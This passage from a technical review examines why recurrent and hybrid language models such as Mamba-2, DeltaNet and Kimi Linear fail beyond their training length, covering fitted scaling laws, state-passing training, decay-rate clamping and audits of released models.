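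$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N - 4.469$$

The numbers make sense with N in millions of state values and T in thousands of tokens. Each additional token of training length then allows for about 193 more values in the state. A second fit gives the longest text from which a model could retrieve a passkey with more than 95% accuracy:

$$T_{\text{recall}} = 4.756\,(1.365^{N} - 1) - 0.742$$

The table applies both formulas to five of the models.

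| Model parameters | State values | Training length needed to learn forgetting (fitted) | Longest text with reliable passkey recall (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 1.6 million | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| 85 million | 2.4 million | 7,900 | 4,500 |
| 130 million | 4.8 million | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | 62,000 | 258,000 |
| 780 million | 19.3 million | 95,000 | 1.9 million |

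The last row is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues found that the 780-million-parameter model still generalized poorly at training lengths below 128,000 tokens, and they lacked the resources to test longer ones. If any of those runs used more than 95,000 tokens, the line is too low at this size. If the longest used 64,000, the result is consistent with the line. The line fits the other models very closely (R² above 0.999), but it rests on at most five points and gives a negative training length for the smallest model. For Kimi K3, whose recurrent state holds 109 million values, the line gives a required training length of about 560,000 tokens. This is little more than a guess, because K3 uses a different update rule and also has attention layers.

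"Training length" in this law is also hard to interpret because each sequence started from the final state of the previous one, in chains of 12, with gradients stopped at each boundary. A model with a training length of 32,000 could therefore be trained on states almost 400,000 tokens old. So the threshold may depend less on the age of the states in training than on how far back the gradients propagate. However, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu got good results on long text after brief training from non-empty states, without such long sequences.

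The linear and exponential laws can both hold because they concern different kinds of text. In ordinary text, the amount of new information is roughly proportional to the text's length, and the capacity of the state is roughly proportional to its size, so the length at which the text outgrows the state increases linearly with the state's size. In the passkey test, the filler repeats and the model needs to keep only five digits, however long the text is. Chen and colleagues argue that recall length can then grow with the number of possible states, which is exponential in the number of values the state holds. This makes exponential growth possible but does not explain the particular curve. They also note that a model trained on this task could in principle ignore the filler and handle texts of any length.

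The steepest part of the curve depends on the 370-million-parameter model. Its 256,000-token limit was also the length of the longest text tested, so its real limit may be higher. Prediction loss was a poor guide to recall, because many versions of the models in these experiments had nearly equal loss but very different passkey accuracy.

### Decay rates as the cause

Lu and colleagues trace the failure to the decay rates. They found that Mamba-2's layers contain some base rates that preserve almost everything and others that erase almost everything. They argue that the preserving rates let the state grow too large on long text, while the erasing rates make parts of it vanish. The first claim agrees with Chen and colleagues. The second adds that some channels may forget too fast, in which case the best correction differs from layer to layer.

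They tested this explanation by multiplying either ρ or Δ by 2 or 3 throughout the model. Both changes have the same effect on α, but a larger Δ also strengthens every write. Multiplying ρ gave much lower perplexity on long texts than multiplying Δ, which supports the view that decay needed correcting and that stronger writes do harm. For the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, a constant multiplier on ρ reduced perplexity at 64,000 tokens from 1,479 to 13.2 but raised it at 2,000 tokens from 9.5 to 11.1.

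The same treatment, faster forgetting, worked badly on the older Mamba design, so it is not a general fix. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, it raised perplexity at 2,000 tokens from 9.7 to 44.7, and perplexity at 64,000 tokens was still 114.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a separate multiplier for each layer, using 20 texts of the target length. For the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 at 64,000 tokens, fitting ρ gave a perplexity of 4.7 and fitting Δ gave 27.5. At 2,000 tokens, a length the original model already handled well, both fitted versions had a perplexity of about 4.4, less than half the original's. The fitting must therefore have improved something besides long-run stability, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the two fitted versions. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, fitting ρ raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average from 8.75 to 14.98. This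 is a large gain, but the score is still low, so stable prediction had not made the model good at using long texts.

The length at which the state started to grow depended on the kind of text. The jump came between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens on books but earlier on ProofPile, a collection of mathematical texts, where the largest state norm rose from 175 at 2,000 tokens to 893 at 4,000. A 4,000-token test would therefore have detected the jump on ProofPile but not on books.

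### Too many facts in a short text

Long texts usually contain more information, so most of these experiments do not separate the effects of length and load. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, varied only the load. They gave Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, between 15 and 160 key-value pairs and padded every text to 1,200 tokens. The model answered slightly more than 80% of the questions correctly when there were few pairs, but recalled only a few individual facts when there were the most. It had trained on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens, so unfamiliar length cannot explain the drop.

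Small models trained from scratch showed the same pattern. All were trained to retrieve up to 128 pairs from 384 tokens. Models with larger states held more pairs, but most held fewer than 128. Testers can therefore overload a model's memory without a long run.

Ben-Kish and colleagues also tested a method that splits a long text into pieces, gives the model each piece separately with the question, and continues from the piece that yields the most confident answer. In the key-value test, accuracy no longer depended on the number of pairs. On LongBench, scores rose by 14% for Falcon3-Mamba, 28% for Falcon-Mamba and about 50% for two other recurrent models. Most of these models had trained on texts at least as long as those in the benchmark, which again suggests that memory can overfill even at lengths seen in training. But the method also brings the relevant passage closer to the question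 and removes distractions, so overload may not be the whole explanation. Falcon-Mamba's gain on the harder LongBench v2, from 2.8% to 27.7%, is little evidence about memory, because the questions have four options and guessing yields 25%.

### Failures that need no full memory

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested whether lack of room in the state explains poor retrieval. They gave two Mamba-2 models a name followed by a phone book, then asked for that person's number. Giving the name first meant that the models had much less to store. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew, even though the number has only ten digits (about 33 bits) and each layer's state has about a million values.

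The researchers then put the word "target" in front of the relevant entry. On long phone books, this more than doubled the accuracy of the first model, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Its accuracy still declined as the phone books got longer, but much less than before. The second model, which Mistral built for code, behaved similarly.

The reason is the step size Δ, which gates each write. Yarden and colleagues recorded its values on the number's ten digits in the marked version and inserted them into an unmarked run, which raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Inserting the unmarked values into the marked version lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gates on those ten tokens by a large enough factor made retrieval almost perfect, and a small enough factor made it fail almost completely. The memory could hold the number, but without the mark the model wrote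 it too weakly.

A model computes its gates separately in each layer, from that layer's representation of the current token. With the mark, a simple classifier needed only one or two layers to tell from this representation whether an entry was relevant. Without the mark, the classifier needed nearly ten layers to reach its best accuracy, and the gates took several more to reflect the difference. Changing the gates helped most in the early and middle layers, so some of these layers had already written to memory before the gates could favour the right entry.

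These results rule out lack of room as the explanation for this task, but not interference. A larger Δ writes the number more strongly and also erases more of what the memory held before, so the number stands out better against the other entries. If the gates had kept those entries out, there would have been less interference. Saturation may therefore partly result from poor selection, in which case a larger state would relieve the saturation without improving the selection.

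The failure can also occur early in a run. Each entry takes roughly 15 to 18 tokens, so the 150-entry phone book used for most tests of NVIDIA's model has under 3,000 tokens, which is shorter than the 4,000-token training length given in the model's name. A short test can find this weakness if it contains enough similar entries.

### Delta-rule layers

Chen and colleagues excluded Gated DeltaNet and other designs that go beyond simple decay, and Yarden and colleagues tested only Mamba-2. The two scaling laws, the measurements of first-token retention and the gate experiments therefore concern an older kind of layer than the one in Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8. However, the more general finding, that performance deteriorates beyond the training length, also appears with the delta rule.

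In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) trained delta-rule models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and measured perplexity up to 16,384. The standard version, DeltaNet, got worse with length, while a version that makes three corrections per token instead of one got only slightly worse. Siems and colleagues suggest that the three-correction version forgets faster. One correction erases the state along a single direction, so clearing a memory with 128 key dimensions takes at least 128 tokens, or about 43 with three corrections per token. A version with two corrections also did better than a DeltaNet with the same number of parameters and more heads, but still benefited from a separate decay gate. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' account, although Siems and colleagues did not measure how long entries last.

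There is less evidence on the gated version, Gated DeltaNet. Its original paper, *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), reports mixed results on six benchmarks at up to 20,000 tokens, with Gated DeltaNet relatively robust. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) tested small models with longer stretches of noise between relevant items than in training. Accuracy dropped more steeply for Mamba-2 than for either Gated DeltaNet or plain DeltaNet.

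The most detailed delta-rule experiment points to a different cause, the update rule's failure to reach a good state. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* used models of 12.5 million parameters that read the rows of a table and then classify new rows. Training tables had at most 1,000 rows. All the recurrent designs got worse beyond two to four times that number, DeltaNet more sharply than plain accumulation. The researchers then froze a trained DeltaNet and used gradient descent to search for the best possible state for a table of 128,000 rows. With that state, the model outperformed a comparable attention model, so the memory had enough room for the task.

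The size of the state was not the main problem either. In plain linear attention, holding the state's magnitude constant during training did not prevent the decline, and the state's direction kept moving away from its direction at 1,000 rows. For DeltaNet, the paper also attributes the decline to the write rate β, which the model had learned to lower over the course of a table, but not by enough for longer tables.

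To see the problem with β, suppose a memory estimates an average by moving a fraction β of the way towards each new value. With β fixed at 0.1, the variance of the estimate never falls below about 5% of the variance of a single value, because recent values always count too much. With β = 1/t, the estimate is the plain average of all t values, and its variance falls to 0.01% of that of a single value after 10,000 values. Multiplying DeltaNet's write rate by 256/(t+256) had a similar effect. Performance kept improving beyond 1,000 rows and declined only slightly on very long tables.

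This remedy is nearly the opposite of Chen and colleagues', because DeltaNet had been overwriting too much. The difference probably comes from the task, since every row of a table matters equally, while new facts in text often replace old ones. At position 128,000, the modified rule writes at 0.2% of its learned strength, so a language model using it could hardly update its memory when a file changed or a person moved.

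A single entry can also make a delta-rule memory useless by growing too large. When Zhang and colleagues replayed one of the failed Gated DeltaNet-2 runs, they also tracked the state's effective rank, which measures how many directions hold a substantial part of its content. Long before the state overflowed, its effective rank fell quickly towards one and stayed there, because one pattern had grown much larger than all the others.

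## Experiments that change the state a model starts from

If a model fails late in a run because its training never included the memory states that occur there, then starting training from those states should fix the failure, even if the training texts stay short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by changing only what the memory contained before the first token of each training sequence.

### The unexplored states hypothesis

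They hypothesize that a model trained on short sequences from an empty memory reaches only some of the attainable states, which are the states it would reach if it processed input indefinitely. They also hypothesize that if training continues long enough, the model overfits to the states it has reached and performs poorly in the others.

The evidence for the first part comes from models trained from scratch on sequences of different lengths. When the training sequences were too short, perplexity rose steeply beyond the training length, and larger models needed longer sequences to avoid this. The state also changed beyond the training length. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, its spread nearly doubled.

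The second part is based on a Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested at several points during training. The Chinchilla rule, a common guide to how much training data a model needs, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.7 billion for this model. The model began to fail on long text only after training on more than 7.5 times that amount. Developers often train small models much longer. In *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2, Dao and Gu (2024) used 300 billion tokens, about 11 times the Chinchilla amount for the 1.3-billion-parameter version and 115 times for the smallest.

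Other training choices matter too. In a 45-million-parameter model, raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training worsened performance beyond 1,024 tokens. Both versions trained on sequences of the same length, so the length of training sequences does not alone determine how a model behaves on longer ones.

The main experiments start from the public Mamba-2 models. Reports give their training length as either 2,048 or 8,000 tokens, and the evidence favours 2,048. Gu helped to create Mamba-2, and Dao and Gu write that it had the same training set-up as the original Mamba, which was trained at 2,048. The heads that kept 99.7% of the first token's strength after 8,000 tokens therefore did so over almost four times the training length.

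### How much old text affects a prediction

To see what goes wrong in a long run, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare two predictions for the same next token. The model makes one after reading the whole text and the other after starting with an empty memory at position t. They call the distance between the two Effective Remembrance:

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac12 \sum_{w} \left|\, q(w \mid x_0,\dots,x_T) - q(w \mid x_t,\dots,x_T) \,\right|$$

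The sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. If the model gives "Paris" 70% and "Rome" 30% after the whole text, and 60% and 40% after the recent part alone, the distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 if the first t tokens make no difference to the prediction and 1 if the two predictions have no token in common. In ordinary text, it should be near 0 when t is small, because dropping a few very old tokens should hardly matter, and should rise as t approaches T.

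For the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 at T = 8,192, the curve rose almost at once and then slowly fell. Two runs that shared nearly all their text still produced very different predictions if one lacked the opening. Dropping the first 4,096 tokens changed the prediction almost completely. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that a model that always starts from a zero state relies on the first few tokens to fill it quickly, and overfits to them.

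The measure applies the argument about two copies of a memory. If old content fades, a copy that read the opening and a copy that did not should end up nearly the same, and here they did not. The measure cannot be used to tell which of the two predictions is wrong. Both may be poor, because at t = 4,096 even the shorter run is twice the training length. A high value can also be correct, for example when the answer to a question is at the beginning of the text.

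### Four starting states

A non-empty start needs no change to the model's equations. If $h_{-1}$ is the starting state and $A_{s:t}$ the product of the decay factors from token s to token t, the state after token t is

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} A_{s+1:t}\, B_s x_s \;+\; A_{0:t}\, h_{-1}$$

The starting state adds one term to each later state, and that term fades like any other old entry. In a channel with a decay factor of 0.999, about 13% of it is left after 2,048 tokens. With a factor of 0.9999, about 81% is left, so the model has to predict the whole training sequence with old content still in its slowest channels.

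Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared four kinds of starting state, each closer to what a long run produces than the one before:

- Random noise has the same spread in every layer and head.
- Fitted noise takes its mean and variance for each head from the final states of recent training sequences.
- State Passing uses the actual final state of another, unrelated text.
- Truncated backpropagation through time cuts a long text into chunks and starts each chunk from the state at the end of the previous one. Gradients do not cross the boundary between chunks.

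They trained three public Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps with each method. At half a million tokens per step, that is about 50 million tokens, or 0.02% of the original training.

| Starting state in further training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | No repair | No repair |
| Fitted noise | Large improvement | Large improvement | No repair |
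| State Passing | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 tokens |
| Chunks of long texts | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 tokens |

All four methods used the same number of steps, so extra training alone cannot explain why the last two succeeded. Success depended on how realistic the states were. This fits the hypothesis well, because noise also takes the model outside its usual range of states, but into states that no text produces. Random noise did work on a smaller model of 125 million parameters when the level was suitable, but too much harmed the model and too little had no effect.

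Buitrago Ruiz and Gu take the failure of fitted noise on the largest model as a sign that the values in its state depend on one another in complex ways. They may be right, but the noise may also have failed for a simpler reason. It used a single mean and variance for all the values in a head, while Chen and colleagues found heads in which a few channels held most of the variance. Noise fitted to each value separately would have preserved that pattern without any dependence between the values, and it might have worked.

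State Passing did about as well as training on consecutive chunks, so the earlier text did not have to be related to the new text. It extended Mamba-2's stable range from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens in 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training. It also fixed the original Mamba (after 1,000 steps), gated linear attention (GLA, which uses decay without error correction), and a small RWKV-6 model trained on sequences of only 256 tokens.

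### How old the passed states are

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu start each training batch from the final states of the previous batch, which itself started from the final states of the batch before it. The ages of the states therefore add up across batches. Although the extension to 128,000 tokens is more than sixty times the training length, the model had already trained on memory states much older than a single training sequence could produce. According to their own summary of the work, State Passing and training on chunked long texts differ only in the order of the data.

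The chain breaks when the memory is cleared, which happens with a probability of 10% so that the model also stays good at starting from nothing. The probability that at least k sequences precede the current one without a break is

$$P(K \ge k) = 0.9^k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the state is therefore on average about 18,400 tokens old at the start of a sequence and about 20,500 at the end.

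| Age of the starting state | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|
| Empty | 10% |
| At least 2,048 tokens | 90% |
| At least 32,768 tokens | 18.5% |
| At least 65,536 tokens | 3.4% |
| At least 131,072 tokens | 0.12% |

These shares apply once the chains have had time to form. In a run of 100 steps, the average starting state is closer to 16,600 tokens old. In a run of 500 steps with about 250 sequences per batch, only around 130 sequences would begin from a state more than 131,000 tokens old. The model therefore performs well at 128,000 tokens after training from few states that old and many that were tens of thousands of tokens old.

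Testers can use the same shortcut by starting each test from a state saved at the end of an earlier text, so they don't need one unbroken run for every test. The saved state has to come from suitable text, because a chain of unrelated web pages may leave a different memory from one long programming session. The evidence that State Passing closely matches chunked texts comes only from prediction on the Pile, a general collection of English text.

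### Larger states that work

The repaired 130-million-parameter model works with larger states than the original, but the spread of those states no longer changes much after position 2,048. A monitor with a fixed limit on state size could therefore flag the working model and pass the broken one. A more informative monitor would compare a model's late states with its own states at lengths where tests have shown that it works.

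The new stability also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that State Passing changed how the model updates its memory, so that late states now resemble earlier ones. The model may therefore have learned to avoid the states in which it used to fail, rather than to work in them. A further experiment could test this by freezing the parts of each layer that control decay and writing, and training only the parts that read from memory. If the model then recovered on long text, it would have learned to use the same late states in which it had failed before.

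### Using text from beyond the training length

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use "length robustness" to mean stable perplexity on long text. A model can achieve this without using the earlier text, so they used three tasks to test for more than length robustness.

BABILong hides the facts needed for simple reasoning questions in long stretches of other text. A 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained with State Passing did clearly better than the original model, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning on the task. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu describe its performance as reasonable up to 256,000 tokens. The fine-tuning used empty starting states and short sequences, but the benefit of State Passing remained, which suggests that later training stages need not undo it.

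For passkey retrieval, the researchers used fitted noise as the starting state, because the state just after a model has output the passkey would be an odd starting point for another text. They fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The 780-million-parameter model then retrieved the passkey perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, and models fine-tuned with fitted noise handled texts at least twice as long as models with ordinary fine-tuning did. The fix therefore had not simply made the models discard earlier text. However, a model trained on this task can learn to ignore the filler, which doesn't help with text where any part might matter later.

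Copying leaves less room for such shortcuts. Small models trained from scratch on strings of 50 to 100 tokens were tested on copying strings of 300. Accuracy per character was 0.27 with ordinary training and 0.47 (±0.11) with State Passing. State Passing helped, but the model still got more than half of the characters wrong, so familiar states alone do not give a model a copying method that works at any length.

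### Unfamiliar states or a failure to forget

Chen and colleagues attribute the same failures to the model never learning to forget. Both explanations predict that longer training sequences help, that larger models need longer sequences, and that too much training on short sequences does harm. The explanations also overlap, since Chen and colleagues describe the failure as a kind of overfitting to states that are not varied enough.

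Even the most convincing experiment for the forgetting account is consistent with both accounts. Subtracting all text older than the last r tokens removes interference, but it also gives the memory exactly the state it would have after a run of r tokens, and the model encountered such states in training. Either effect could explain the improvement.

The two studies differ on how long the training sequences must be. According to the line Chen and colleagues fitted, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 needs sequences of about 62,000 tokens to learn to forget, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu stabilised that model with sequences of 2,048. Passing states between sequences doesn't by itself explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues did this too, and for short sequences it was evidently not enough. However, they tested on a million tokens rather than 128,000, so the repaired model might still collapse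 somewhere between those lengths. They also stopped passing a state on after 12 sequences, so with 2,048-token sequences their states were at most about 24,600 tokens old, whereas Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's State Passing sometimes produces far older ones. Running the repaired 370-million-parameter model on a million tokens would show whether the test length explains the difference.

A more direct test is to measure how much of the first token each head keeps before and after State Passing. If the model has learned to forget, the heads that used to keep 99.7% should now keep much less. If they still keep nearly everything, the model must have learned to work with a fuller memory. Effective Remembrance drops after State Passing, which suggests forgetting but doesn't prove it, because a model can also learn to disregard content that is still in its state.

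Experiments can also vary a state's age separately from the number of facts it holds. One test would start from a state produced by 100,000 tokens of repetitive text with few facts, and another from a state produced by 1,500 tokens packed with facts. In each test, the model would then have to recall something it had just read. The old state should do worse if the problem is unfamiliarity, and the full state should do worse if the problem is crowding.

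Existing results cover parts of this comparison. Falcon-Mamba becomes overloaded on short, crowded lists, and HGRN-2 and RWKV-6 fail on pages of line breaks. Both kinds of input are rare in training text, so their unfamiliarity may contribute to the failures. Together, though, the results suggest two separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### A pace fitted to the training length

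A study of images suggests that models learn something else from the length of their training sequences. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba models to redraw handwritten characters. The model reads small patches from random places in the image, each with its coordinates, then must fill in the patch at any requested location. Because the patches come in random order and may overlap, a longer sequence just gives more information about the same image.

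The models drew best at about twice the largest number of patches used in training. At about four times that number, quality fell sharply and was soon worse than if the model had always drawn the average image. Questions about the image did much less damage than patches, and their number could grow to about 16 times the training number before performance declined. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that questions are easier to process because they add nothing new to the state. If so, a test's token count is a poor measure of how much it has changed the memory state.

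Rathjens and colleagues saw no effect of state size on the length at which their models failed, so they could not reproduce the account of Chen and colleagues. The models Rathjens and colleagues used were tiny and had the original Mamba design, so this is weak evidence against a law fitted to Mamba-2 models with millions of state values. However, their curves for different training lengths looked much like those of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu.

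In one experiment, the models read 16,384 patches from one image and then the same number from another. Halfway through the second image, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches showed only the new picture, while a model trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the old one. The model trained on shorter sequences forgot faster, which is the opposite of what the forgetting account would suggest. By then, both models had read at least four times their training length, so the comparison may not hold for states in which the models work well.

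The models seem to have learned a pace suited to the length of their training sequences. Those trained on short sequences made new information available quickly and then lost it. Those trained on longer sequences were worse at first but improved as the sequence went on, even for patches they had already seen. When Rathjens and colleagues gave the model the sequence length in advance, it did better within the training range and worse beyond it. Training on up to 65,536 patches improved performance on long sequences but worsened it on short ones. Training that covers more memory states may therefore worsen early performance, and a developer who trains for late states should check for this.

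### Delta-rule models and hybrids

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied designs that rely on decay and left hybrids to later research. Most large recurrent models now combine the delta rule with attention, so it is unclear how well the repair works in them, and results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* directly tests State Passing on tables. The method reduced GLA's decline on long tables but lowered DeltaNet's performance overall. The task may be part of the reason, because a passed state contains rows from a different table with different rules for the labels, whereas all the earlier rows in a long table are relevant. DeltaNet has no decay to clear the old table from memory. It also infers its position from what it has read and writes more weakly later on, so a used memory could lead it to write too weakly at the start of a new table.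 Training on longer tables improved performance on long tables but lowered it on short ones. State Passing depends on the passed states being samples of the states that the model would reach in use, and in this case they probably were not.

Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, trained small Gated DeltaNet models on sequences of about 1,000 tokens and tested them on up to 128,000. In one task, the model had to follow a fixed set of rules from step to step, and accuracy stayed near 42% at every length. In the other, it had to keep 128 key-value pairs available for later questions, and accuracy fell to 25.6% at the longest length even though the number of pairs stayed the same. A stable result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the same design will be stable on another.

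Jiang's explanation is that a model learns to store a fact properly only if the training signal from a later question can change how the model writes the fact. When Jiang blocked gradients from crossing boundaries placed every 128 tokens, accuracy on the key-value task was 0.6%, compared with 96.3% for full training. State Passing and chunked training also block gradients at the end of each sequence, so they let a model practise in late states but do not teach it what to save for a question several sequences later. Jiang strengthened the signal where it had become weak on its way back through the sequence, which raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 25.6% to 41.7%. In a language model with 12 Gated DeltaNet layers and one layer of local attention, the method lowered average loss on books of 128,000 tokens by only about 0.006, in a single training run. It made some results worse for a larger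 model on one of the artificial tasks.

In hybrids, the attention layers can fail before the recurrent layers. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares three 3-billion-parameter models that generate text in blocks and were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. All three found a hidden item almost perfectly within that length. At 2,000 tokens, the attention model succeeded in 12% of cases, the hybrid in 53% and the Mamba model in 76%. The attention layers in these models encode positions and were not trained on positions that high, so training with late recurrent states would not have removed the weakness. Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 have no position encoding in their attention layers, so they should not have this weakness.

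Attention layers and recurrent layers also affect what each other learns. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) used a task that combines tracking a changing situation with recalling facts. The attention layers tended to learn shortcuts that worked only at the training length. When the attention layers began training later than the recurrent ones, accuracy stayed above 90% on sequences three times the training length.

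State Passing raises a further difficulty in a hybrid with full attention. If only the recurrent state is passed on, the recurrent layers contain traces of a text that the attention layers have no record of, whereas in an ordinary long run both kinds of layer have processed the same text. An experiment that faithfully reproduces a late point in a run would therefore have to pass on the attention record as well, and that record grows with every token.

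## Audits of released models and very long streams

Most models in these experiments were small or had been trained only on short sequences. Developers of large released models also train them on long texts, which should prevent some of the failures. If the weights are public, anyone can measure how fast each part of the memory decays and check whether a test was long enough for that part to settle.

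### Slow channels in Kimi Linear

Amirkhanyan and Cheng made this check on Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B, a hybrid with 20 KDA layers. Each row of a KDA state matrix corresponds to one key channel and has its own decay rate, and the model has 81,920 such channels. They estimated the channels' retention horizons first from the weights alone, with simulated inputs, and then from the decay that the instruction-tuned version computed while processing educational web pages.

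| Measurement | Horizon above 8,000 tokens | Above 64,000 | Above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version, from weights | 0.61% | 0.20% | 0.048% |
| Instruction-tuned version, from weights | 0.51% | 0.16% | 0.037% |
| Same version, 2,000 tokens of live text | 6.7% | 1.1% | 0.034% |
| Same version, 8,000 tokens of live text | 11.0% | 3.5% | 0.27% |
| Same version, 16,000 tokens of live text | 12.1% | 4.2% | 0.34% |

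Most channels lose information almost immediately, and the median horizon estimated from the weights is about one token. But 12.1% of the channels is still about 9,900 channels, and 0.34% is about 280 channels. In the layer with the most slow channels, 28% of channels had horizons above 8,000 tokens on the longest texts.

The shares calculated from the weights alone were 9 to 26 times lower than those measured on 16,000 tokens of live text. KDA computes its decay from the input, so simulated inputs can miss slow decay that real text produces. The shares also rose with the length of the text, possibly because the gates take their input from lower layers, whose own states change during the run. An audit on 2,000 tokens would have found only a tenth of the channels with horizons above a million that appeared at 16,000 tokens. An audit on short text can therefore underestimate how long the tests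 need to be.

A slow channel is still filling when a typical test ends. The table gives the share of its final level that a channel reaches under a constant input:

| Horizon | After 16,000 tokens | After 128,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 64,000 tokens | 22% | 86% | 100% |
| 1 million tokens | 2% | 12% | 63% |

These figures assume that a channel's horizon describes its behaviour over a whole text, which may not be true. For their own models, Amirkhanyan and Cheng define the horizon of a channel as an average over tokens:

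$$\tau_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[-\frac{1}{\ln f_t}\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the share of the old content that the channel keeps at token t. Suppose a channel alternates between keeping 99.999% and keeping 90%. Its horizon alternates between 100,000 and about 9.5 tokens, so the average is about 50,000. But the channel loses about a tenth of its content every two tokens, and an entry fades to 37% within 19 tokens. The average is never shorter than the real horizon and can be far longer. If the figures for Kimi Linear use the same average, some of the channels in the table may be cleared regularly.

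Clamping the horizons gives a better indication of whether slow channels matter. The clamp caps $f_t$ at $e^{-1/\tau_{\max}}$, which is 0.99976 for a maximum horizon of 4,096 tokens. It leaves faster decay unchanged and requires no retraining. On texts of 16,000 tokens, a maximum of 4,096 lowered Kimi Linear's perplexity from 9.50 to 9.24 overall, and from 11.34 to 10.90 over the last 2,000 tokens. A maximum of 16,384 had almost no effect. The clamp hardly changes a channel that already clears itself regularly, so the improvement suggests that some channels held old content that made predictions worse.

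The harm was small, and Amirkhanyan and Cheng attribute the model's stability to its long-context training. They did not show that the clamp is harmless. It may remove facts from much earlier in the input that the model would need later, and perplexity would barely change. The model also relies on different decay rates. When Amirkhanyan and Cheng replaced the rates in each head with four averages over neighbouring channels, perplexity at 16,000 tokens rose to 26.7.

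### Clamping models trained on short sequences

Amirkhanyan and Cheng also trained their own KDA hybrids, using only sequences of 8,192 tokens. The models in one group had 12.5 billion parameters and seven recurrent layers for every attention layer. They tested this group on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, giving four answer choices and adding extra text to reach each test length. The models answered 75.0% of questions correctly at 8,000 tokens, 65.6% at 32,000 and 50.3% at 64,000.

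With horizons clamped to 8,192 tokens during training, the score at 64,000 tokens was 75.4%. The unclamped figure averages three training runs and the clamped figure averages two. Clamping only at test time worked about as well, raising one model's score from 44.5% to 75.0%. These scores come from 128 questions per set and have a standard error of about 4 points. With 512 questions, the models clamped in training scored 72.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so a score of 50.3% corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers, and 75.4% to about two thirds.

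The clamp makes the model forget faster, yet it helps the model answer questions about a longer text. After 64,000 tokens, a clamped channel keeps at most about 0.04% of an entry, so the recurrent layers cannot have carried facts from the beginning of the text to the question. The attention layers keep an exact record of the text and can still read those facts directly. Most likely, the slow channels had been disrupting the model's use of this record, and the clamp stopped that. A hybrid's exact record therefore only partly protects it from unfamiliar recurrent states.

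Further training on short sequences made the failure worse. For a hybrid with 6.5 billion parameters, increasing the training data from 15 to 30 billion tokens lowered perplexity at the end of 8,000-token texts from 12.4 to 11.0, but raised it at the end of 32,000-token texts from 15.7 to 621. A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would therefore have preferred the model that did much worse at 32,000. Each figure comes from one run, but the pattern matches the one that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found in Mamba-2.

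Training on longer sequences also fixed the failures in the 12.5-billion-parameter design. After continued training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, a KDA hybrid scored 72.7% on HotpotQA at 64,000 tokens, close to the clamped models. The failures in Amirkhanyan and Cheng's models, which were trained on short sequences, therefore don't reliably indicate how Kimi Linear would behave, although they show what its slow channels could do without training on long sequences.

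### Separating recurrent failures from attention failures

When a hybrid fails on long text, its recurrent layers or its attention layers may be responsible. Amirkhanyan and Cheng separated the effects of the two in their largest models, which have 63.1 billion parameters and four recurrent layers for every attention layer. The attention layers have no position encoding. One model used KDA, and the other used their own design, Systolic Linear Attention (SLA), in which 64 neighbouring channels share one decay rate.

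Besides the clamp, they tried a correction to the attention layers. As a text gets longer, attention can spread over more and more irrelevant tokens. The correction makes it more selective by multiplying each query by

$$1 + \alpha \ln\frac{T}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

With α = 0.5, a text four times the training length gives a factor of 1.69. α was set to 0.5 for SLA and 0.25 for KDA. The table gives perplexity over the last 4,000 tokens of 32,000-token texts, followed by accuracy on a retrieval test with eight hidden items.

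| Change at test time | KDA | SLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353.4; 15.6% | 13.8; 18.6% |
| Clamp on horizons | 7.7; 48.4% | 12.1; 21.9% |
| More selective attention | 380.7; 18.8% | 8.5; 84.4% |
| Both | 8.0; 74.2% | not reported |

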